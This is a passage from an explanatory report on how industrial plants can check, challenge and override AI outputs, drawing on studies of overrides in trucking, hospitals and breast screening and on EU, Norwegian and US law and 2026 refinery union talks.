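**Later inspection.** The crew can take the replaced pump apart or compare the level sensor with a gauge. Inspectors should also check outputs that nobody overrode, since these include the missed errors, but this takes a lot of work. Of the 940 unchallenged outputs at each plant, 20 were wrong at Plant A and 45 at Plant B. A random sample of 100 from each plant would turn up about two errors at Plant A and five at Plant B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sampling high-stakes outputs more heavily would use inspectors' time better.

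Engineers can simulate the night in a plant model, starting from the reactor's true level, once with the feed at 100 and once at 108. The results are more convincing when the reactor is well understood than when the model leaves out a rare failure.

In a blind second review, another engineer judges the case without knowing what the AI system proposed, what the operator did or how it turned out. This shows whether the override was reasonable on the evidence available. If that evidence was false, the review can't show whether the output was wrong, so the engineer should give one opinion from the screen as it was at 02:10 and another after seeing the technician's reading.

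Showing people an opinion but hiding that it came from AI may make little difference. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI was the first reader of breast scans and people were the second. The human readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had flagged, seven when they knew the first reader was AI and six when they didn't. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

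In silent running, the AI system keeps making proposals, but the software records them without showing them to operators. Engineers then compare the hidden proposals with what operators did unaided. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) uses this method to record what an algorithm would have recommended to people who work without it. Silent running is a cheap way to test a new system, but it can't show how operators would have reacted to the proposals.

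Test staff insert outputs they know to be wrong and count how many of them operators catch. If staff planted 20 errors and operators performed as they do in the example, Plant A would catch 12 and Plant B two. The true catch rate would plausibly be between 36% and 81% at Plant A and between 1% and 32% at Plant B. Because these ranges don't overlap, 20 planted errors can distinguish the two plants, whereas inspecting 100 ordinary outputs probably could not.

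### Safety limits on planted errors

Most planted tests of operators, like those of reviewers, belong on the training simulator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in overseers' training. CISA and ASD's ACSC give similar advice for testing the AI system itself. They want operators to try it first on separate test equipment, then on realistic systems that control nothing, and only then in production.

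Simulator results are probably too flattering, because people who expect errors look harder for them. A session with 20 errors in 40 outputs is also very unlike a year with 50 in 1,000. A site that wants more realistic results could plant a few errors in live operation under strict conditions:

- The software that enforces holds also blocks every planted output, so it can't reach the equipment even if everyone misses it.
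- Nobody plants a false alarm or hides a real one, since either could weaken people's response to genuine danger.
- Testing stops during upsets, startups and open challenges.
- The screen reveals the test as soon as the operator responds, before he or she changes anything else.

The last condition excludes many outputs. An operator who believes a planted prediction of a feed increase may open the cooling valve in advance, which could upset the reactor. Live tests therefore suit only advice that nobody needs to prepare for, such as a suggested inspection date. Workers should know that tests take place, and the site should report results only for whole groups, because secret tests of individuals would discourage the candour that the log depends on.

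### Do overrides improve results in industry?

No published study seems to measure whether overriding AI makes a running plant safer. The nearest industrial evidence comes from truck maintenance. *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) studied about 700 heavy trucks belonging to an American consumer-goods company. In March 2020 the company bought an AI tool that warned technicians when an engine was likely to break down. The study compared the six months before the purchase with a 20-month period that began a year after it.

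Technicians repaired the truck in the same week after only 36.6% of the most serious alerts. They would have made some of those repairs anyway, and the researchers estimate that an alert raised the chance of a repair by 18 percentage points. A manager who saw that nearly two-thirds of these alerts were not followed by a repair that week might conclude that technicians were wasting the tool.

On the study's figures, only about one serious alert in seven came in a week with a breakdown, though repairs may have prevented some breakdowns. Harris and Yellen estimate that technicians with the tool achieved 85% of the savings possible from better repair decisions, or $240 to $480 per truck a year. Most of the benefit came from skipping unnecessary repairs when there was no alert.

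The savings are less certain than they sound because they come from an economic model. Repairs and breakdowns were about as frequent after the tool arrived as before, but repair costs had risen in the meantime, possibly because of the pandemic, so the researchers used the model to estimate what would have happened at constant costs. The findings apply fairly well to predictive maintenance in a plant, where skilled people also weigh an AI warning against the cost of a repair. They are weak evidence about the reactor at 02:10, because the technicians decided week by week and the main consequence of an error was a broken-down truck.

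Two field experiments at retailers of car and spare parts measured the effect of human changes to automated decisions more directly, with opposite results. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, letting merchants override the software's decisions cut profit by 5.77%. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, letting them change the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation.

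One possible explanation is that people do better when they correct the software's information than when they replace its answer. An operator would be correcting its information by entering the technician's gauge reading as the reactor's level. But the experiments differed in other ways, so this is only a guess. The overrides that cut profit overall still raised it for products whose sales were growing, where the merchants may have had information the software did not yet have. By analogy, operators' overrides may help most during startups or with new raw materials, and least in steady running. However, results measured in lost profit are a poor guide to how people behave when the danger is an explosion.

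Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites a study in which analysts were more likely to override mistaken AI recommendations than correct ones, as Plant A's operators are. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding comparison, since a plant may not know in advance which is better. Gaube and colleagues treat outperforming both people and AI alone as the most ambitious goal of oversight, beyond taking over when AI fails and catching its errors. *READY or Not* recommends measuring the success rate of human review instead of assuming that review helps.

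### What hospitals have learned from overridden alerts

The largest body of research on overrides concerns software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Medical researchers count almost any prescription that goes ahead despite a warning as an override, including cases where the doctor ignored the warning. The findings therefore apply best to protective outputs such as AI alarms, but only loosely even there, because most of the prescription software follows fixed rules.

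*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had experts review 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions in primary care. They judged 158 of the overrides (32%) to be inappropriate. In 302 cases, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. So in many of these overrides, the doctor had at least said they would follow the advice. An operator who overrides an AI speed limit on a pump but posts someone beside it may be doing much the same.

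Inappropriate overrides are associated with more harm than appropriate ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a study that found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This doesn't show that the overrides caused the injuries, since inappropriate overrides may have been more common among sicker patients. Still, it suggests that reviewing a sample of overrides gives information that the override rate can't. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* makes the same point about nurses, whose overrides may reflect duplicate messages or sound clinical decisions. It recommends also tracking how many alerts each role receives, whether anyone could act on them, and what happened to patients afterwards.

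It is harder to show that the warnings themselves prevent harm. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* reviewed 32 studies and found that only five had a primary outcome related to harm, and only one of those five found a significant effect. Most of the positive results concerned steps in the process, such as whether doctors changed a prescription. A plant's records would have the same weakness if they counted upheld challenges but not injuries, leaks or damaged equipment.

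### Formal review of disagreements in breast screening

British breast screening has a procedure much closer to a challenge. Two people read each scan, and if they disagree, others decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with AI in the past records of about 45,600 women. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then decided the disputed cases. At one of the two centres, they also reviewed cases where both readers wanted a recall. Doctors already knew which women had developed cancer in the 39 months after screening.

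Overall, the arrangement with AI did no worse than two human readers. Review cut the share of women without cancer who would have been recalled from 11.8% to 3.2%. But the reviewers also overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman did have cancer. In 80 of those cases, doctors found the cancer only after this screening, either when symptoms appeared or at the next round three years later. In a log that ended with the reviewers' decisions, these 80 overrides would have looked like successful corrections.

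The reviewers' doubts were often reasonable. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the location of the cancer was known, the AI system was right that there was cancer but had marked the wrong place.

The study is good evidence that a careful review can discard mostly false alarms but also some true ones. AI also shifted the workload, halving the number of readings by people but raising the number of disputed cases by 53%. The findings apply only partly to industrial plants, because the decisions did not affect anyone's care and the reviewers could not send a technician to look. In a plant, an inspection can often settle a disagreement within hours, so reviewers should do better if they have time to ask for one.

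### How behaviour changes with repeated use

All these results depend on when researchers measure them. Operators may be suspicious of an optimiser in its first week and hardly look at its proposals a year later. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed such changes. They propose measuring four effects.

| Effect | Comparison | Invented result |
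|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the AI system against no use | 88% against 80%: +8 points |
| Habituation | Long-term use against first use | 82% against 88%: −6 points |
| Global | Long-term use against no use | 82% against 80%: +2 points |
| Skilling | Long-term users without the AI system against people who never had it | 74% against 80%: −6 points |

A one-week trial would show an eight-point gain, but only two points would last. The skilling effect matters especially for fallbacks, because the site relies on its operators' unaided skill when an output is on hold.

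Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects by having some people always use the system, some never use it, and others start or stop at different times. The simplest version needs at least two people for each period, so a year of monthly periods would take 24 operators. Precise estimates could take hundreds or thousands. Few plants have that many operators, and those who share a control room influence one another, which violates an assumption of the method. Several sites could instead run the study on training simulators and pool their results.

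The paper models three ways that people might change, but does not observe them. People may accept more and more outputs regardless of quality, lose trust each time the algorithm errs, or gradually learn which outputs to doubt. With a mostly reliable optimiser, both blind acceptance and good judgement can produce a falling override rate. Planted tests could distinguish them, because the share of errors caught falls with blind acceptance and rises with good judgement. Kasneci and Kasneci suspect that blind acceptance is a common danger, since a long run of satisfactory outputs builds reliance and severe failures are too rare to correct it.

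### When to investigate, retrain, narrow or switch off

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting performance indicators for AI and reviewing them regularly with operators and suppliers. No published trial has tested the triggers proposed below.

| What the records show | Response |
|---|---|
| Two upheld challenges with the same cause | Investigate the cause and look for other outputs that depend on it |
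| An unexplained rise or fall in the override rate | Inspect a sample of outputs, both overridden and accepted |
| Errors that cluster in one condition, such as startup | Narrow the AI system to advice in that condition |
| Errors in many conditions after an update | Restore the previous version, then retrain and retest |
| Operators catch too few planted errors | Narrow the AI system's authority, even if its own error rate is unchanged |
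| A wrong output that only luck kept from hurting someone | Switch the function off at once and investigate |

The fifth trigger is easy to overlook. An optimiser that is wrong 5% of the time may be acceptable at one plant but not at another, because its safety depends partly on the people who check it.

Thresholds based on counts need to allow for chance. If reviewers normally uphold two challenges a month and these arise independently, five or more will occur by chance in about one month in 19. A threshold of five would therefore trigger an unnecessary investigation about every year and a half, which is a small burden. Switching off a useful function that often would be harder to justify, so the threshold for a shutdown should be higher unless the errors are dangerous.

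Retraining is often the wrong fix. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that fired because doctors opened a task before the pharmacists had finished their part. The alert needed to fire at a different time. Retraining the optimiser would not free a stuck level sensor either. When retraining is appropriate, engineers should use cases with a confirmed outcome, since a rejected output may have been correct.

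Narrowing the set of alerts can work well. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which a later review judged clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them. Making alerts harder to override is riskier. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert that was almost impossible to bypass and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

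Before a site switches a function back on, the AI system should run silently long enough to meet the conditions in which it failed. If an optimiser failed during startups, a month of good proposals in steady running would be weak evidence that it now handles startups well.

### What happens when the rate becomes a target

A manager who set an override target of under 3% for Plant A would halve the number of overrides without making the optimiser any better. Operators would first stop overriding the outputs they were unsure about, and some of those outputs would be wrong. A minimum target would work no better, because operators could meet it by overriding trivial outputs.

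Pressure on individuals can distort override records in either direction. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* reports research from two German business schools, which found that employers often penalise workers for overriding AI even when the workers' own decision was better. In the *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) experiment, people concerned about how others would see their reliance on AI followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell from about 81% to 78%. The study's rough calculation suggests that they replaced advice that was right 85% of the time with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time. This was an online task with images and no physical danger, but an operator who wants to look competent might reject sound proposals for the same reason.

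Some of the bias against overrides also appears in published research. Singh and colleagues note that earlier models of clinicians' overrides were designed to suppress or audit them rather than learn from them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding not harm people's careers in organisations that measure them on throughput.

Targets are safer when they apply to the company's own duties. For example, a site could promise to repair the fault behind every upheld challenge within 30 days and publish how often it succeeds. Reviewers could still improve that figure by upholding fewer challenges, so someone outside production should regularly recheck a sample of rejected challenges.

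## What laws, regulators and union agreements require

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of some dangerous AI systems, and older European safety law requires employers to control dangerous work. These laws can require a plant to let people overrule an AI system, but they don't require it to hold a disputed output, name someone to decide or set a deadline. A site can still adopt a challenge procedure with these steps by choice.

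### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

The AI Act's main duties on oversight and logging apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be classed as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and AI that evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. It doesn't include refining or chemical production.

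A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, and the law requires a third party to assess the product.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, no longer counts as one unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

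The feed optimiser is a hard case under this definition. Its supplier sells it to raise production, but its proposal could overfill the reactor if a level sensor stuck. The supplier could argue that the sensor failed and the optimiser worked as designed, or that the trip would act before anyone was hurt. Even if that argument failed, the optimiser would still have to be a component of a regulated product to count as high-risk. A reactor is pressure equipment, but software that a plant buys years later to choose the feed rate is probably not part of the vessel. Most AI that optimises refineries and chemical plants, including Evonik's system in Germany and Belgium, is therefore unlikely to be high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to finish them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation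 Timeline* (2026).

The amendment also takes machinery out of most of the Act. The camera that stops a metal press when someone reaches in will instead come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must add AI requirements to that law. Those requirements must reflect the Act's rules on human oversight, logging, quality management and incident reporting. The list omits Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use AI. A manufacturer would have to build a camera system that people can oversee, but these rules would not require the factory to assign anyone competent to oversee it. General workplace law may partly cover this.

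### When the duties begin

The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| AI system | Rules | Start date |
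|---|---|---|
| Alarm that protects a gas supply network | High-risk, listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that rates workers' performance | High-risk, listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs third-party assessment | High-risk, regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Camera that stops a press to protect workers | Machinery rules, with AI requirements still to come | By 2 August 2028 |
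| Optimiser that proposes a reactor's feed rate | Probably none of these | None |

As of December 2026, no plant has a duty under Article 14. Some plants will use AI that stays exempt for much longer, because a supplier that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether retraining a system on new plant data would be a significant change.

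Employers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the risk class of the systems they use. They originally had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding as best they could, but the European Union weakened this duty in July, and they no longer have to guarantee any particular level. A refinery could probably comply with a short course that never showed operators a wrong AI proposal.

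### What Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, to remain aware of automation bias, to interpret the system's output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Other articles add duties for suppliers and for the organisations that use the systems. The 2026 amendment left Article 14 and the main duties on logs and users unchanged.

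| Part of a challenge | Nearest duty in the AI Act | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | People assigned to oversight can disregard, override or reverse an output | Whether anyone else may object |
| Hold | A stop function halts the system, and users suspend a system that may be dangerous | How to hold one output while the system keeps running |
| Reviewer | Users assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority | Who settles a disagreement |
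| Deadline | Suppliers report serious incidents within 15 days at most | How long a decision may take, and what happens if nobody decides |
| Record | The system logs events, and users keep the logs for at least six months | Whether the log includes the objection, the reason and the decision |

If the feed optimiser were high-risk, its supplier would have to give the operator a way to refuse the increase. The plant would comply with Article 14 if the operator could refuse it at 02:12, even if nobody sent a technician to the reactor and the optimiser used the same bad reading at 02:20. The user's duty to suspend a dangerous system might apply once the technician had found the fault, but suspending it would switch off the optimiser altogether. Before then, the operator's doubt may not be enough to trigger the duty.

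When a high-risk AI system identifies someone remotely by face or another physical trait, the EU AI Act generally bars the user from acting on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act requires a second opinion only in this field and has no equivalent rule for reactors. It gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on listed high-risk systems, but excludes critical infrastructure from that right.

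Article 26 of the EU AI Act lets industrial plants organise their staff and activities as they see fit when they carry out the supplier's oversight measures. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the Act doesn't require the workers' agreement.

The logging duty is similarly loose. Logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system, but they can do that without recording why an operator disagreed. They must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires self-learning safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year.

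Standards may add some of the missing detail. According to Danish Standards, companies will be able to use several of them, including the draft European logging standard prEN 18229-1, whatever the risk level of their AI. A refinery whose optimiser is not classed as high-risk could adopt such a standard voluntarily or require it in a supplier's contract.

### Norway's offshore rules

Norway's offshore safety rules mostly state the result a company must achieve and let it choose the method. They apply whatever technology runs the platform, so giving a task to AI doesn't exempt a company. Companies must decide in advance how they will compensate for an impaired safety system, and must know at all times which systems are impaired. If a platform relies on an AI gas alarm as a safety system, these duties should cover suspending the alarm.

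These rules are harder to apply to a disputed proposal from an optimiser. The company must operate safely, but it can choose between a formal challenge, a phone call to the shift manager and a rule that operators always make the final decision. The regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, wrote to the industry about AI in 2025. A regulator can set out its expectations in a letter, but it can't create a legal duty that way. An inspector could still ask a company to show that its chosen method controls the risk.

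### The United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main American workplace safety regulator, has no standard specific to AI. Its general duty clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Refineries and many chemical plants must also follow its process safety management standard, which requires them to assess the effect on safety, update their procedures and authorise the change before they change their technology.

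Installing the feed optimiser would need that review. Its later proposals would not, provided they stayed within the unit's documented operating limits, and 108 tonnes an hour may well do so. The standard requires a plant to assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators, but that requirement does not cover disputed setpoints. Offshore, under the stop work rule, an official decides when work resumes, but only after someone has stopped it.

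The guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners comes closer to the full procedure, since it recommends written intervention procedures and a way back to conventional control. No plant has to follow it, but it could make it easier for OSHA to enforce the general duty clause. OSHA must first show that a hazard is recognised, and a public warning from several governments that AI can mislead plant operators would help it do so.

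### What refinery workers sought in 2026

Unions can sometimes win contract terms that the law doesn't require. The United Steelworkers' *An Introduction to the National Oil Bargaining Program* describes a programme that covers more than 30,000 American oil workers in over 200 bargaining units. National talks deal with issues including pay, health and safety, and protection against layoffs, and local unions then negotiate conditions at each site.

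The United Steelworkers included a proposal on AI in the 2026 refinery contract talks. Mike Smith, chairman of the union's bargaining programme, said it was there "to protect us as we try to understand the impacts on our sector", according to Inspectioneering's *United Steelworkers Union Sets Proposals for Next Refinery Worker Contract* (2025). OPIS's *US Refineries, Union to Begin Contract Talks in January* reports that he later said the union wanted to stop new technology from displacing or diminishing its members or their jobs.

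Hours before the old contract expired on 1 February, the union and the companies still disagreed on standards for using AI in the plants, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Union, Marathon meeting as strike deadline looms for US refineries* (2026). One source complained that Marathon Petroleum, which was negotiating for 26 companies, was addressing AI but not "in a good way".

The union adopted a four-year agreement on 6 February. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Union agrees to U.S. refineries contract, averting nationwide strike* (2026) reports that it raises pay by 15% over the four years and adds a $2,500 signing bonus, and mentions no terms on AI. The World Socialist Web Site's *Workers furious after USW announce sellout deal for 30,000 refinery workers* (2026) reports that the union's programme had called for guarantees that AI would not eliminate jobs, and that the deal has no binding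 language to that effect. The site is hostile to the union's leadership. It also notes that the union's brief announcements left out the contract terms, so a side letter on AI remains possible.

None of these accounts mentions a demand for a right to challenge AI outputs. The union's public statements were mainly about jobs, and it is unclear what the proposed standards for AI use contained. The agreement lasts four years, so the next scheduled chance to negotiate the subject nationally is in early 2030.

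BP refused to treat the national agreement as binding at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana. It wanted the union to waive its right to bargain over the operational effects of AI and automation, Allwork.Space reports. BP told reporters that its proposals were "not unique or novel", according to Great Lakes Now's *Inside the nearly 5-month labor lockout at BP's Whiting refinery* (2026). Pay and job cuts were also in dispute. BP locked the workers out on 19 March, and nearly 700 were still out shortly before Thanksgiving, according to FOX Chicago's *Locked-out BP workers could owe thousands in unemployment benefits*.

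Such a waiver could prevent a union from negotiating a challenge procedure, because who reviews a disputed output, how long the reviewer has and who may read the override log would all probably count as operational effects of AI. The union also claimed that BP wanted to install AI surveillance systems, according to CBS News' *BP Whiting refinery initiates lockout after failed contract negotiations with USW members*. Workers with no say over an override log might reasonably see it as another surveillance system.

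### Should the law require a challenge procedure?

The best argument for a legal duty is that companies have a weak incentive to act without one. Holds and night reviewers cost money every month, while the accident they are meant to prevent may be decades away or never happen. Local agreements such as the one at Norco could help, but only where a union is strong enough to get one. Contractors are the most likely to be left out, as the crew in the Xcel tunnel was. A company's own promise not to punish challengers is also weak protection, because the company can withdraw it.

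There are also good arguments for leaving the design to each site. A single statutory deadline would suit some hazards badly, and a rule that every challenge suspends the output would silence gas alarms when workers challenged them. No plant trial has tested the complete procedure, so legislators could easily write the wrong details into law, and AI in control rooms is changing faster than most safety regulations. A legal duty to name a reviewer might also lead sites to record a name but do little actual review.

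These objections apply mainly to detailed rules. A short duty could apply to any AI system whose wrong output could kill or seriously injure someone or cause a major release. The employer would have to let anyone at risk challenge an output and protect them from reprisal for doing so. It would also have to name the person who decides the challenge, keep a record, and settle in advance what happens to the output during the review and if the deadline passes. The site would choose its own deadlines, tiers and fallbacks, as fuel tank owners do with response times under API 2350, and explain them to the regulator.

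The scope of the duty should depend on the possible harm rather than on the AI Act's high-risk class, which would probably miss the feed optimiser. The Commission can't easily close that gap through the new machinery rules, because those must reflect the Act, which contains no challenge procedure. National safety regulators are better placed to close it. They could begin with the few plants where AI changes settings without approval, and publish the results before extending the duty to others. They should not wait for an accident, as the American offshore regulator did with ultimate work authority.

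Inspectors could also test the procedure in practice. With the site's agreement, an inspector could visit at night, ask an operator to challenge a harmless AI proposal, and check whether the setpoint stays unchanged and whether the named reviewer answers the phone.
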